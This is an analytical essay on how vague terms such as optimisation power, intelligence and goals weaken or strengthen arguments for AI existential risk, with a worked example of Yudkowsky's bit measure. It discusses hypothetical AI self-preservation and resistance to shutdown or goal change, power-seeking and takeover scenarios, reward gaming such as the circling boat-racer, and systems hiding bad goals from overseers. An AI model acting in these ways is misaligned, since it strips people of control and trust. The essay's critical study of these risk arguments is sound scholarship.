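# Optimisation power, general intelligence and goals: vague concepts in arguments about AI risk

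## What the three concepts mean and which arguments use them

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, because a very capable system might pursue an aim its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Many versions of this argument depend on three informal concepts. Optimisation power is, roughly, how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks and environments. A goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about. Writers on AI risk often use all three without explaining how to measure them.

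Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, that most arguments for "existential accidents" rely on toy thought experiments and "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals". Existential accidents are safety failures extreme enough to derail civilisation. Garfinkel granted that such concepts have some force, but found it unclear how strong a source of evidence they are.

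Garfinkel also complained that the published case consisted mostly of one book and one author's essays, and that most of it dated from before the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hardly any sceptical experts had answered it point by point, and many AI researchers who encountered a summary of it found it implausible. He acknowledged that he was not a technical researcher and that none of his concerns was decisive. He still thought AI safety and governance were worth working on. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, and he thought a merely plausible path to one put these fields "head and shoulders above most areas". By his count, fewer than a hundred people were then working on them with the very long term in view.

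The complaint applies to only some of the arguments for worrying about AI. Garfinkel also discussed the danger that competition over AI leads to war between great powers, and that early decisions about AI become permanent. He had doubts about these too, but they concerned historical precedent and how long the effects would last. The argument about war, for example, doesn't depend on what it means for a machine to have a goal.

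### The classic argument in six premises

The best-known form of the accident argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the standard scenario, as Garfinkel summarises it, a single system makes a massive jump in capability over a short time. Researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways that violate what they meant. The stock illustration is a paperclip factory whose owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise production, whereupon it turns all the world's resources into paperclips. As a list of premises, with the concepts that each one uses in brackets, the argument runs:

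1. Developers will build AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. (General intelligence)
2. Soon afterwards AI will improve AI, and the gains will feed on one another until some system far surpasses every human being. (General intelligence, optimisation power)
3. That system will have a goal. (Goals)
4. The goal will differ from what people want. (Goals)
5. The most effective means to the goal will harm people, for instance by using up resources that they need to live. (Goals, optimisation power)
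6. People will be unable to stop or correct the system. (Optimisation power, general intelligence)

Bostrom stated the conclusion with some care. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating such a machine, as quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

Premise 2 is the oldest part of the argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly surpass human intelligence. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) summarises the whole argument in two sentences, saying that a self-improving AI could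 become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals, and that if those goals differ from ours the result could be disastrous. That version does not state premise 5, although the step from "different" to "disastrous" depends on it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that has no premise about rapid self-improvement. Carlsmith claims that by 2070 it will become feasible to build "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems; that there will be strong incentives to build them; that systems with the intended aims will be much harder to build than systems that only look attractive to deploy; that some of the latter will seek power over people; that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Here "powerful" covers general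 intelligence and optimisation power, and "agentic" covers goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024) also treats power-seeking and rapid improvement as separate arguments, with rapid improvement as one of several reasons to expect systems capable enough for the power-seeking argument to apply. Rejecting premise 2 therefore answers only some versions of the argument.

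### The concepts in everyday terms

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes optimisation power as the ability to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost every way of arranging them would fail to be a car, so designing one means finding a rare arrangement that works. Planning is the same kind of search among possible futures. A stronger optimiser can hit a smaller target, and Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure this in bits. A chess program, for example, has to pick out winning moves from a much larger number of legal ones. Yudkowsky remarks that an opponent of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, can predict that it will win far more easily than predict its moves or the final position. Predicting where the balls end up after a billiard shot, by contrast, normally requires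 following every collision.

The "general" in general intelligence refers to breadth, the ability to learn very different kinds of work. A roofer who retrains as a bookkeeper will start badly, but she can still use her reading, her habits of planning and her capacity to learn from correction. After a year or two she does competent work in a trade that has almost nothing in common with her old one. Deep Blue, a chess computer, lacked this breadth and could not have mended a roof. MIRI's *The Problem*, a recent statement of the case for alarm, describes the aim of the leading AI companies in these terms, as AI that can do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to dealing with people.

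The word "intelligence" also carries associations that AI researchers do not intend. Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological studies in which laypeople linked intelligence with being creative, socially competent and careful, and saw it as at odds with being dishonest or unreliable. A machine might be intelligent in the researchers' sense and have none of these virtues. To avoid these associations, Muehlhauser and Helm write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence".

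A thermostat is the usual minimal example of a system with a goal. It switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. Describing it as aiming at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour well, but so does describing the sensor and the switch without mentioning an aim. Writers on AI risk generally have in mind something more flexible, though they do not require a human psychology. For MIRI, a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has desires or emotions. MIRI's example is the leading chess program, Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does but changes its plans at once when an obstacle appears.

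Writers on AI risk distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial mind with final goals such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi for ever.

### Policies, rewards, utilities and two theses about goals

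More formal treatments use three terms from machine learning and decision theory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, without explaining why the system acts that way. The thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on with probability 1 below 20 degrees. If a chess program chooses evenly between two openings, its policy gives each a probability of one half.

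A reward function is a numerical signal that scores a system's states or actions. It is central to reinforcement learning. As Bales and colleagues explain, the designer in reinforcement learning does not specify how to carry out a task. The system attempts the task and receives a reward, and the training process modifies it to do better next time. The designers of one system for a boat-racing game rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points indefinitely instead of racing. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and whether the trained system has a goal, and which one, is a separate question.

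A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Muehlhauser and Helm contrast it with reward. They describe a reinforcement learner as aiming only to maximise the reward it expects, which it might do by tampering with the reward signal, whereas a utility function can assign value to states of the world itself. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain, as Yudkowsky also notes. Suppose someone prefers a sunny holiday to a cloudy one, and a cloudy one to none. This ranking doesn't determine whether they should choose a certain cloudy holiday or a gamble with equal chances of a sunny holiday and none. If the utilities are 10, 7 and 0, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is less than 7, so the certain holiday is the better choice. If the cloudy holiday has a utility of only 3, the gamble is better, although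 the ranking is the same.

Premises 4 and 5 rely heavily on two of Bostrom's theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence: skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't require the agent to examine those ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but Bostrom needs only the point that such a man could still plan superbly. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

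The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not about how likely any particular pairing of intelligence and goal is. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that designers can easily give a machine the goal they choose. It is used in the argument to rebut the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and act on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects that objection with the Kantian tradition in ethics, in which more rational agents understand morality better and are better able to follow it.

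The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful as means in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things. He compares this to filing a tax return, which few people have any inner drive to do but which averts trouble that would get in the way of their other plans. For AI systems, the usual examples are survival, resources, self-improvement and preserving the system's present final goals. A machine whose goal lies in the future has a reason to keep running until then, even if its designers gave survival no value of its own. Bales and colleagues describe a theorem-proving system that could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. They also point out that such assets are less helpful to an agent whose goal is to do nothing,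 which is why the thesis covers a wide variety of goals rather than all of them.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and abstraction

"Fuzzy" and "abstract" can refer to several different faults, which need different fixes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* illustrates them all with the word "child". The word is ambiguous because it can mean either anyone's offspring or only a young person. In the second sense it is vague, because no sharp boundary divides children from adults. It is also general, because it covers boys and girls without distinguishing them. "Abstraction" here means this lack of detail.

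A vague term has borderline cases that no further inquiry can settle. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely would not change that. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people even contradict themselves about such cases, for example when asked whether an elevator is a vehicle. "Human-level AI" is also vague. MIRI expects weaker AI systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and a system that outperforms experts at one task but fails at another that any adult can do is a borderline case. Nobody can then determine whether premise 1 has come true, or when the "soon afterwards" of premise 2 began. Vagueness also allows an argument to reach a false conclusion through small steps that each seem true. A one-day-old is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into an adult, but repeating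 that step 36,500 times leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child.

Ambiguity undermines an argument when a word changes meaning between premises, which is the fallacy of equivocation. An example is the argument that no child should work, everyone is somebody's child, and so nobody should work, where "child" means first a young person and then anyone's offspring. "Optimisation power" can be misused in the same way. Yudkowsky uses it to mean how small a target a process can hit, relative to a given set of possibilities. Muehlhauser and Helm use it to mean the ability to fulfil goals in a wide variety of environments. The chess program Stockfish has a great deal of optimisation power in the first sense, on a chessboard, but almost none in the second. An argument that established the first for some future system and concluded that people could not stop it would have skipped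 a step. Speakers can fix an ambiguity by stating which meaning they intend. Vagueness is harder to fix because any sharp line is a stipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves.

A claim with fewer details is more likely to be true, and Bostrom relies on this when he tries to predict something about a superintelligence while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. But people may support a general claim with one kind of case and then apply it to another. For example, a girl in Africa who has seen that nobody can domesticate the local elephants should become less confident that no elephant can be domesticated when she learns that India has a different species. The phrase "agents with goals" covers Stockfish, humans and the imaginary paperclip maximiser, and what holds for these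 may not hold for the systems that companies build. One difference, which Garfinkel pointed out, is that in the toy scenarios a system first becomes generally capable and then receives its goal, while in machine learning, loosely speaking, developers first specify a goal or a source of feedback and the system becomes more capable under its direction.

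## Setting out the argument and checking that its words keep one meaning

An argument about AI risk can fail even if every premise is true in some sense. Its author may use a word in a modest sense when giving evidence for a premise, and in a more demanding sense when drawing the conclusion. A reader can check for this in four steps:

1. Write the argument out as numbered premises and a conclusion.
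2. Underline each abstract term, including any in the conclusion.
3. For each premise, write down the weakest sense of the underlined terms that would make the premise true.
4. Keep those senses fixed throughout, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Step 3 uses the weakest sense of the word because the evidence usually supports only that sense. If the conclusion follows only when the word has a stronger sense, the argument is missing a premise. A defender may be able to supply the premise, but needs separate evidence for it. The same check applies to arguments that AI is safe.

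### Three claims inside "instrumental convergence"

Premise 5 of the classic argument holds that the most effective means to an AI system's goal will harm people. Its main support is the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims, joined by the word "implying", and that the argument requires a third claim stronger than either:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
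- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of it. He also pursues money to some extent, and hopes to be paid every month, as we would expect from Goal Pursuit. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity. Most expect they would fail, but they also find the idea of such control unappealing.

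The conclusion that humanity will lose its power follows only from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Yet several recent statements of the thesis, including the one by Bales and colleagues, amount only to Goal Realization. This makes it easy to defend "instrumental convergence" by observing that money and computers are useful for most projects, which hardly anyone disputes, and then treat it as showing that AI systems would try to take everything.

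A defender can reply that Thorstad has scruples because he has many concerns. An agent with a single, unlimited final goal would have no such reason to hold back, and for that agent the three claims are nearly the same. This is a fair reply, but it adds the premise that AI systems will have no competing concerns or will give them very little weight. The paperclip maximiser meets this condition only because it was defined that way.

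Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be stronger than the argument requires. In Carlsmith's version, only some deployed systems have to seek power, and their effects can add up. Ten thousand systems that each took slightly more control than their owners intended might together leave people with very little, even if none had sought to rule the world. The argument requires a claim about a "wide range" of agents mainly when nobody knows which goals AI systems will have, because any prediction must then rest on what most goals have in common.

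The word "misaligned" raises a similar problem. Thorstad takes it to mean, roughly, having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense, and it would not be surprising if developers built many such systems. An argument that misalignment would lead to human disempowerment needs a much stronger meaning. Thorstad suggests that the system might either assign far too little disvalue to people losing power or value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it would outweigh that loss.

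The standard examples of misalignment mostly support the weak sense. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These cases show that training can produce goals or behaviour that nobody wanted, but not that this will happen on a catastrophic scale in systems that are far more capable and far more broadly trained.

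The meaning of "power" also needs checking, and Thorstad notes that few versions of the argument discuss it. In the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking, an agent has power to the extent that it is well placed to achieve a range of goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense without threatening anyone.

Thorstad's own reassurance depends on the word "understand", whose meaning can also shift. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this to illustrate that language models understand that such a goal should not be pursued at all costs. The exchange does show understanding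 in the weak sense that the model can give the right reasons when asked. For the answer to be reassuring, a much more capable system would also have to act on those reasons while carrying out a long task. A single conversation is poor evidence that it would, especially since Thorstad observes that a system aiming to disempower people would gain nothing by announcing it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

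Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a charge of equivocation against the classic argument. They reduce it to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. A system can combine any goals with any degree of intelligence.

Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence. Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, so the reader imagines something like a human mind with greater abilities of every kind. In premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end that somebody else has supplied.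 If the word has two senses, the argument is invalid. Using one sense throughout would avoid this problem, but Müller and Cannon argue that neither sense works in both premises.

The first possibility is that both premises concern general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. A machine that outperformed people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so premise 2 looks doubtful. Anyone defending it would have to claim that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon think that human behaviour counts against all four claims.

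If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, premise 2 holds but premise 1 is doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they endanger nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In the stories where a chess machine becomes dangerous, it works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no one able to switch it off. To do so, it has to consider its situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways of carrying out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous machine would need the general's kind of ability. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think that broadly would not also question its goal.

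Müller and Cannon list thoughts that might occur to a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the usual story, the machine can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and can conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances. It apparently cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought but not the second.

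### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström responded within months. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. As far as he can see, every aspect of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals, could serve some goal or other.

He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would, but he expects it to change the goal only rarely. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal.

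Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser then has a good reason, by its own standard, to change its goal. Bostrom had already listed similar cases. For instance, an agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, because otherwise nobody would make a deal with it.

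Häggström answers the list of Go-playing thoughts by separating two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts on the list are weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false. If the speaker instead means that the killing would violate the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and still do it.

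Häggström openly acknowledges that this reply assumes there is no moral truth that would motivate the machine whatever it already wanted. The reply fails only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but accepts that if it does, the argument for existential risk fails. He also admits to some circularity. When a colleague suggested that a paperclip maximiser might come to see that another goal was better, Häggström answered that it would then never have been a paperclip maximiser, which assumes that stable final goals are possible.

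Even if a machine acted on the true morality, people might not be safe, because that morality might not favour human survival. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom considers the possibility that total pleasure is what matters morally. A machine acting on that view might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### What survives of the objection

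When Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, he is fairly clear that by "intelligence" he means instrumental intelligence. He chose this sense because it matters most for working out what a system would do. He also anticipated part of the objection. He writes that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The ambiguity arises when someone combines this thesis with the definition of superintelligence in his later book, which requires a machine to excel in virtually every domain, presumably including ethics.

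The easiest repair is to weaken premise 1. Bales and colleagues say that people could lose control if a machine were highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, even if it didn't surpass them at everything. They suggest the word "supercapability" instead of "superintelligence". A supercapable machine might be a poor moral philosopher. They add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without going through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence.

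The argument as Müller and Cannon wrote it down therefore equivocates, but the repaired version does not. Two of their points still stand. Superhuman play at chess or Go is no evidence for premise 1, even in its weaker form, because the danger comes from breadth. And a machine broad enough to scheme about its electricity supply could probably examine its own goal, so anyone who expects the goal to stay fixed has to explain why. Häggström's explanation works well for a machine with one clear final goal, but is less convincing for a machine whose aims are as mixed and poorly defined as a person's. Häggström doubts whether people have final goals.

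The conclusion also contains an abstract term, "risk". Häggström points out that a risk is any probability above zero, and he judges that the conclusion still stands because nobody can be certain of the tall order. It does stand on that definition, but the same definition makes a great many other things existential risks. Häggström means something stronger, and says in a footnote that he does not regard the probability as tiny. He bases that estimate on a book-length case made elsewhere, and the two premises alone do not support it. Müller and Cannon are also cautious about their own conclusion, allowing that they may have made a mistake and that instrumentally intelligent systems could do very serious damage if people designed or used them badly.

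### What is possible and how developers build AI

Checking the word "can" in premise 2 reveals another gap, because the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers for defending the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then using a stronger claim in its place, which leads them to overstate the chance of hostile AI.

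One such stronger claim, which Garfinkel questioned in his 2018 talk, is that a system becomes capable first and receives its goal afterwards. On this view, people must find the right goal before capable machines arrive. In a 2020 question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel gave two reasons for thinking that goals and capabilities are entangled.

He argued first that a system's goals and abilities take shape together during training, so people have a chance to notice a bad goal early. If someone trains a house-cleaning robot in simulation purely to minimise dust, its behaviour will reveal the mistake long before it learns to take over the world, and probably before it learns a skill as simple as operating door knobs.

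His other reason was that for many useful jobs, almost any hand-written reward function would be obviously unsuitable, from the start or soon after training began. Sensible developers will therefore not deploy robot cleaners or automated city planners until they have better methods, such as training systems to learn what people prefer. On this view, progress in making AI useful brings some progress in making it safe.

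Garfinkel did not claim that this rules out disaster, but he said that two things would have to go wrong for it to happen. Training methods that looked promising would still have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to miss the warning signs until such a system existed. He was sceptical of both, but conceded that his confidence about warning signs depended heavily on his expectation that progress would be fairly continuous, with many systems of intermediate ability in use over several years. If a single training run could produce a huge jump in ability, the risk would be higher.

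Garfinkel was answering a participant who had suggested that a system might look well behaved for as long as it was weaker than people, and that trainers could not provide any situation like being the most powerful agent on Earth. The robot example does not fully answer this worry. People watching a robot that can't yet open doors will notice a goal that causes bad behaviour indoors. They may not notice one that causes bad behaviour only when the robot has far more options, or one that the robot has reason to hide. "Noticing a bad goal" is easy in the first case and may be very hard in the others.

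Another participant said that GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, looked more like a case of separate goals and capabilities. The participant also argued that entanglement, if real, could be worse than separation. Developers might know exactly which goal they wanted and be unable to produce it, because the only process that produces capable systems also gives them other goals.

Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, though he wasn't too worried about it. He did not accept the description of GPT-3. He said that if the model had a goal at all, it was to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and that training had given it that goal and the skill to achieve it together. He thought developers would have to change both to make it write better novels than people do, and he saw no clean distinction between the two changes.

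Later practice gives each side some support. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it a broad range of skills, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The same pre-trained model can become a polite tutor or an abusive character with comparatively little extra training, and in that sense its skills can be separated from its apparent aims. But this further training often also improves its skills, as Garfinkel's account would suggest.

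The orthogonality thesis is consistent with either view because it is not about how people build AI. To support premise 4, that the system's goal will differ from what people want, the argument must show that the training methods developers actually use are likely to produce a harmful goal, and that developers are likely to miss it or go ahead anyway. Garfinkel's critics were arguing for a claim of this kind, which requires evidence about training methods and developers' behaviour.

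### Carlsmith's definitions

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) avoids many of these problems by defining the systems it concerns before arguing about them. They have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
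- Agentic planning: they use models of the world to plan how to achieve objectives, and they carry out those plans.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument then has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

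1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they met in use, than to build ones that would do so but are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power over humans in unintended and high-impact ways.
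5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith also assigns a rough probability to each premise, which he could hardly do without some agreement on what the premises mean.

This version does much better in the four-step check. Müller and Cannon's objection barely applies, because a list of tasks has replaced "superintelligence" and ethical insight is not on it. The green tea enthusiast no longer counts as a problem either, since premise 3 concerns only unintended power-seeking. The step from seeking some power to taking all of it, which Thorstad found hidden in "instrumental convergence", is now premise 5, where a critic can see it and ask for evidence.

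Some of the vagueness remains. On its weakest reading, the definition of advanced capability, which refers to "some set of tasks", would cover a system that outperformed the best humans only at engineering. Such a system might make premise 1 true without being able to overpower anybody, so a reader who accepted premise 1 on that basis should not transfer the same confidence to premise 5. Premise 3 covers a system that would seek a little extra power in a single unusual situation, while premise 4 requires "high-impact" behaviour. Agentic planning requires only that a system make plans in pursuit of objectives, with no condition on how persistently it pursues them.

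Definitions can also change when one writer adopts another's argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises and sets its own claims beside his, with a warning that they are not identical. It pairs his "strategic awareness" with "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both things and still understand very little about how anyone gains power. Evidence of situational awareness is therefore not yet evidence that APS systems exist.

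### How much goal-directedness is enough?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts calls goal-directedness, or how persistently a system pursues its objectives, a vague concept. She considers three reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed: goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with inconsistent preferences will be under pressure to make them consistent. She doubts that these reasons support the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals dangerous.

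Grace considers utility maximisation the dangerous kind. A utility maximiser always does whatever maximises a particular utility function, given its beliefs. Many utility functions would give a system a reason to control every resource that could help even slightly, though Grace notes exceptions, such as a function that is easy to satisfy or one that concerns only the near future. No physical system is a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. She calls real systems that push towards particular outcomes "pseudo-agents" and places them along a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a system that also controls the windows is further along, and one that buys up research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is close to the far end.

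Grace thinks systems could be very useful without being far along this spectrum. She imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. A system could likewise make strategic plans for Walmart and forecast its markets without considering how to manipulate everybody's brains.

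This affects the economic argument in particular. Customers want systems that can work out how to achieve an objective, which favours some goal-directedness. But if utility maximisers tend to cause havoc whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to avoid them. Grace expects the market to favour a level of goal-directedness that gets most of the work done without intolerable side effects. She accepts that this level will probably be higher than is best for society, since some of the harm will fall on people other than the customers.

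Grace accepts that coherence arguments seem to favour utility maximisation, but she questions where the pressure towards coherence would lead. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular. The system notices a conflict over oranges and pears and tries to correct it by valuing the two equally. It has made no progress, because its preferences are still circular: apples beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges equal pears, and pears beat apples. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successes, but says she doesn't know.

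Even if all three pressures favour the kind of goal-directedness the argument needs, their strength is limited, and disaster requires a certain amount of goal-directedness, more than a rock has and perhaps less than a perfect maximiser has. Grace observes that both quantities are empirical and that the usual argument specifies neither. Without knowing them, a proponent cannot say whether the pressures will cause a disaster within a given time, and a critic cannot say whether an opposing pressure, such as customers' dislike of side effects, will prevent one.

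The same gap appears in arguments about values. Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values people want an AI system to have and the values it acquires in training. Nearly everyone expects *d* to be greater than zero, since training is imperfect. But people's values also differ, and few would call it a catastrophe if someone else's fairly similar values shaped the future. Anyone arguing that imperfect training leads to disaster has to estimate how large *d* will be and how large it can safely become.

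## Measuring optimisation power

Premises 2, 5 and 6 of the classic argument all assume that some systems have far more optimisation power than others. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. The calculation starts from a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them, which should be the ranking of the system under study. It then takes the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved:

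optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. Twenty bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million. (Bostrom uses "optimization power" differently, for the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent.)

Suppose ten coins lie in a row and someone wants as many heads as possible. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, and only one is all heads, so achieving it scores 10 bits. Eleven sequences have at least nine heads, so getting exactly nine scores −log<sub>2</sub>(11/1,024), or about 6.5 bits. Five heads scores only 0.7 bits, because 638 of the sequences do at least as well, and ten tails scores zero, because all of them do.

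### What the score depends on

The same row of coins can have very different scores, depending on how the outcomes are counted.

| How outcomes are weighted | Nine heads | Ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence counts equally | 6.5 bits | 10 bits |
| Every number of heads counts equally | 2.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Each coin lands heads 90% of the time | 0.4 bits | 1.5 bits |

In the second row of the table, the outcomes are the numbers of heads from 0 to 10, so ten heads is one outcome in 11 instead of one in 1,024. Only the level of detail in the description has changed. For fair coins it seems natural to count sequences, since each is equally likely, but there is no such natural list of the possible futures of the world.

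The third row changes the baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. If the coins are biased and land heads nine times in ten, ten heads comes up by itself about 35% of the time, so achieving it scores only 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed no optimisation was going on. The observer therefore needs a view about what would happen without optimisation.

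The ranking can also cap the score. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, since half of the possible results satisfy that goal. It would still score about 1 bit if it vaporised the coin and then built a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin was gone. An AI can therefore have a low score and still have enormous effects on everything the ranking leaves out.

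Scores for independent tasks add up, so someone who sets a hundred rows of ten coins to heads scores 1,000 bits, though they are no more skilled than someone who sets one row. Another commenter found it odd that a puzzle-solving machine would become more powerful each time someone hands it the puzzle. He suggested keeping the original score as a measure of the optimisation exerted on one occasion, and measuring a system's power by the average score it could be expected to achieve.

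### Later proposals

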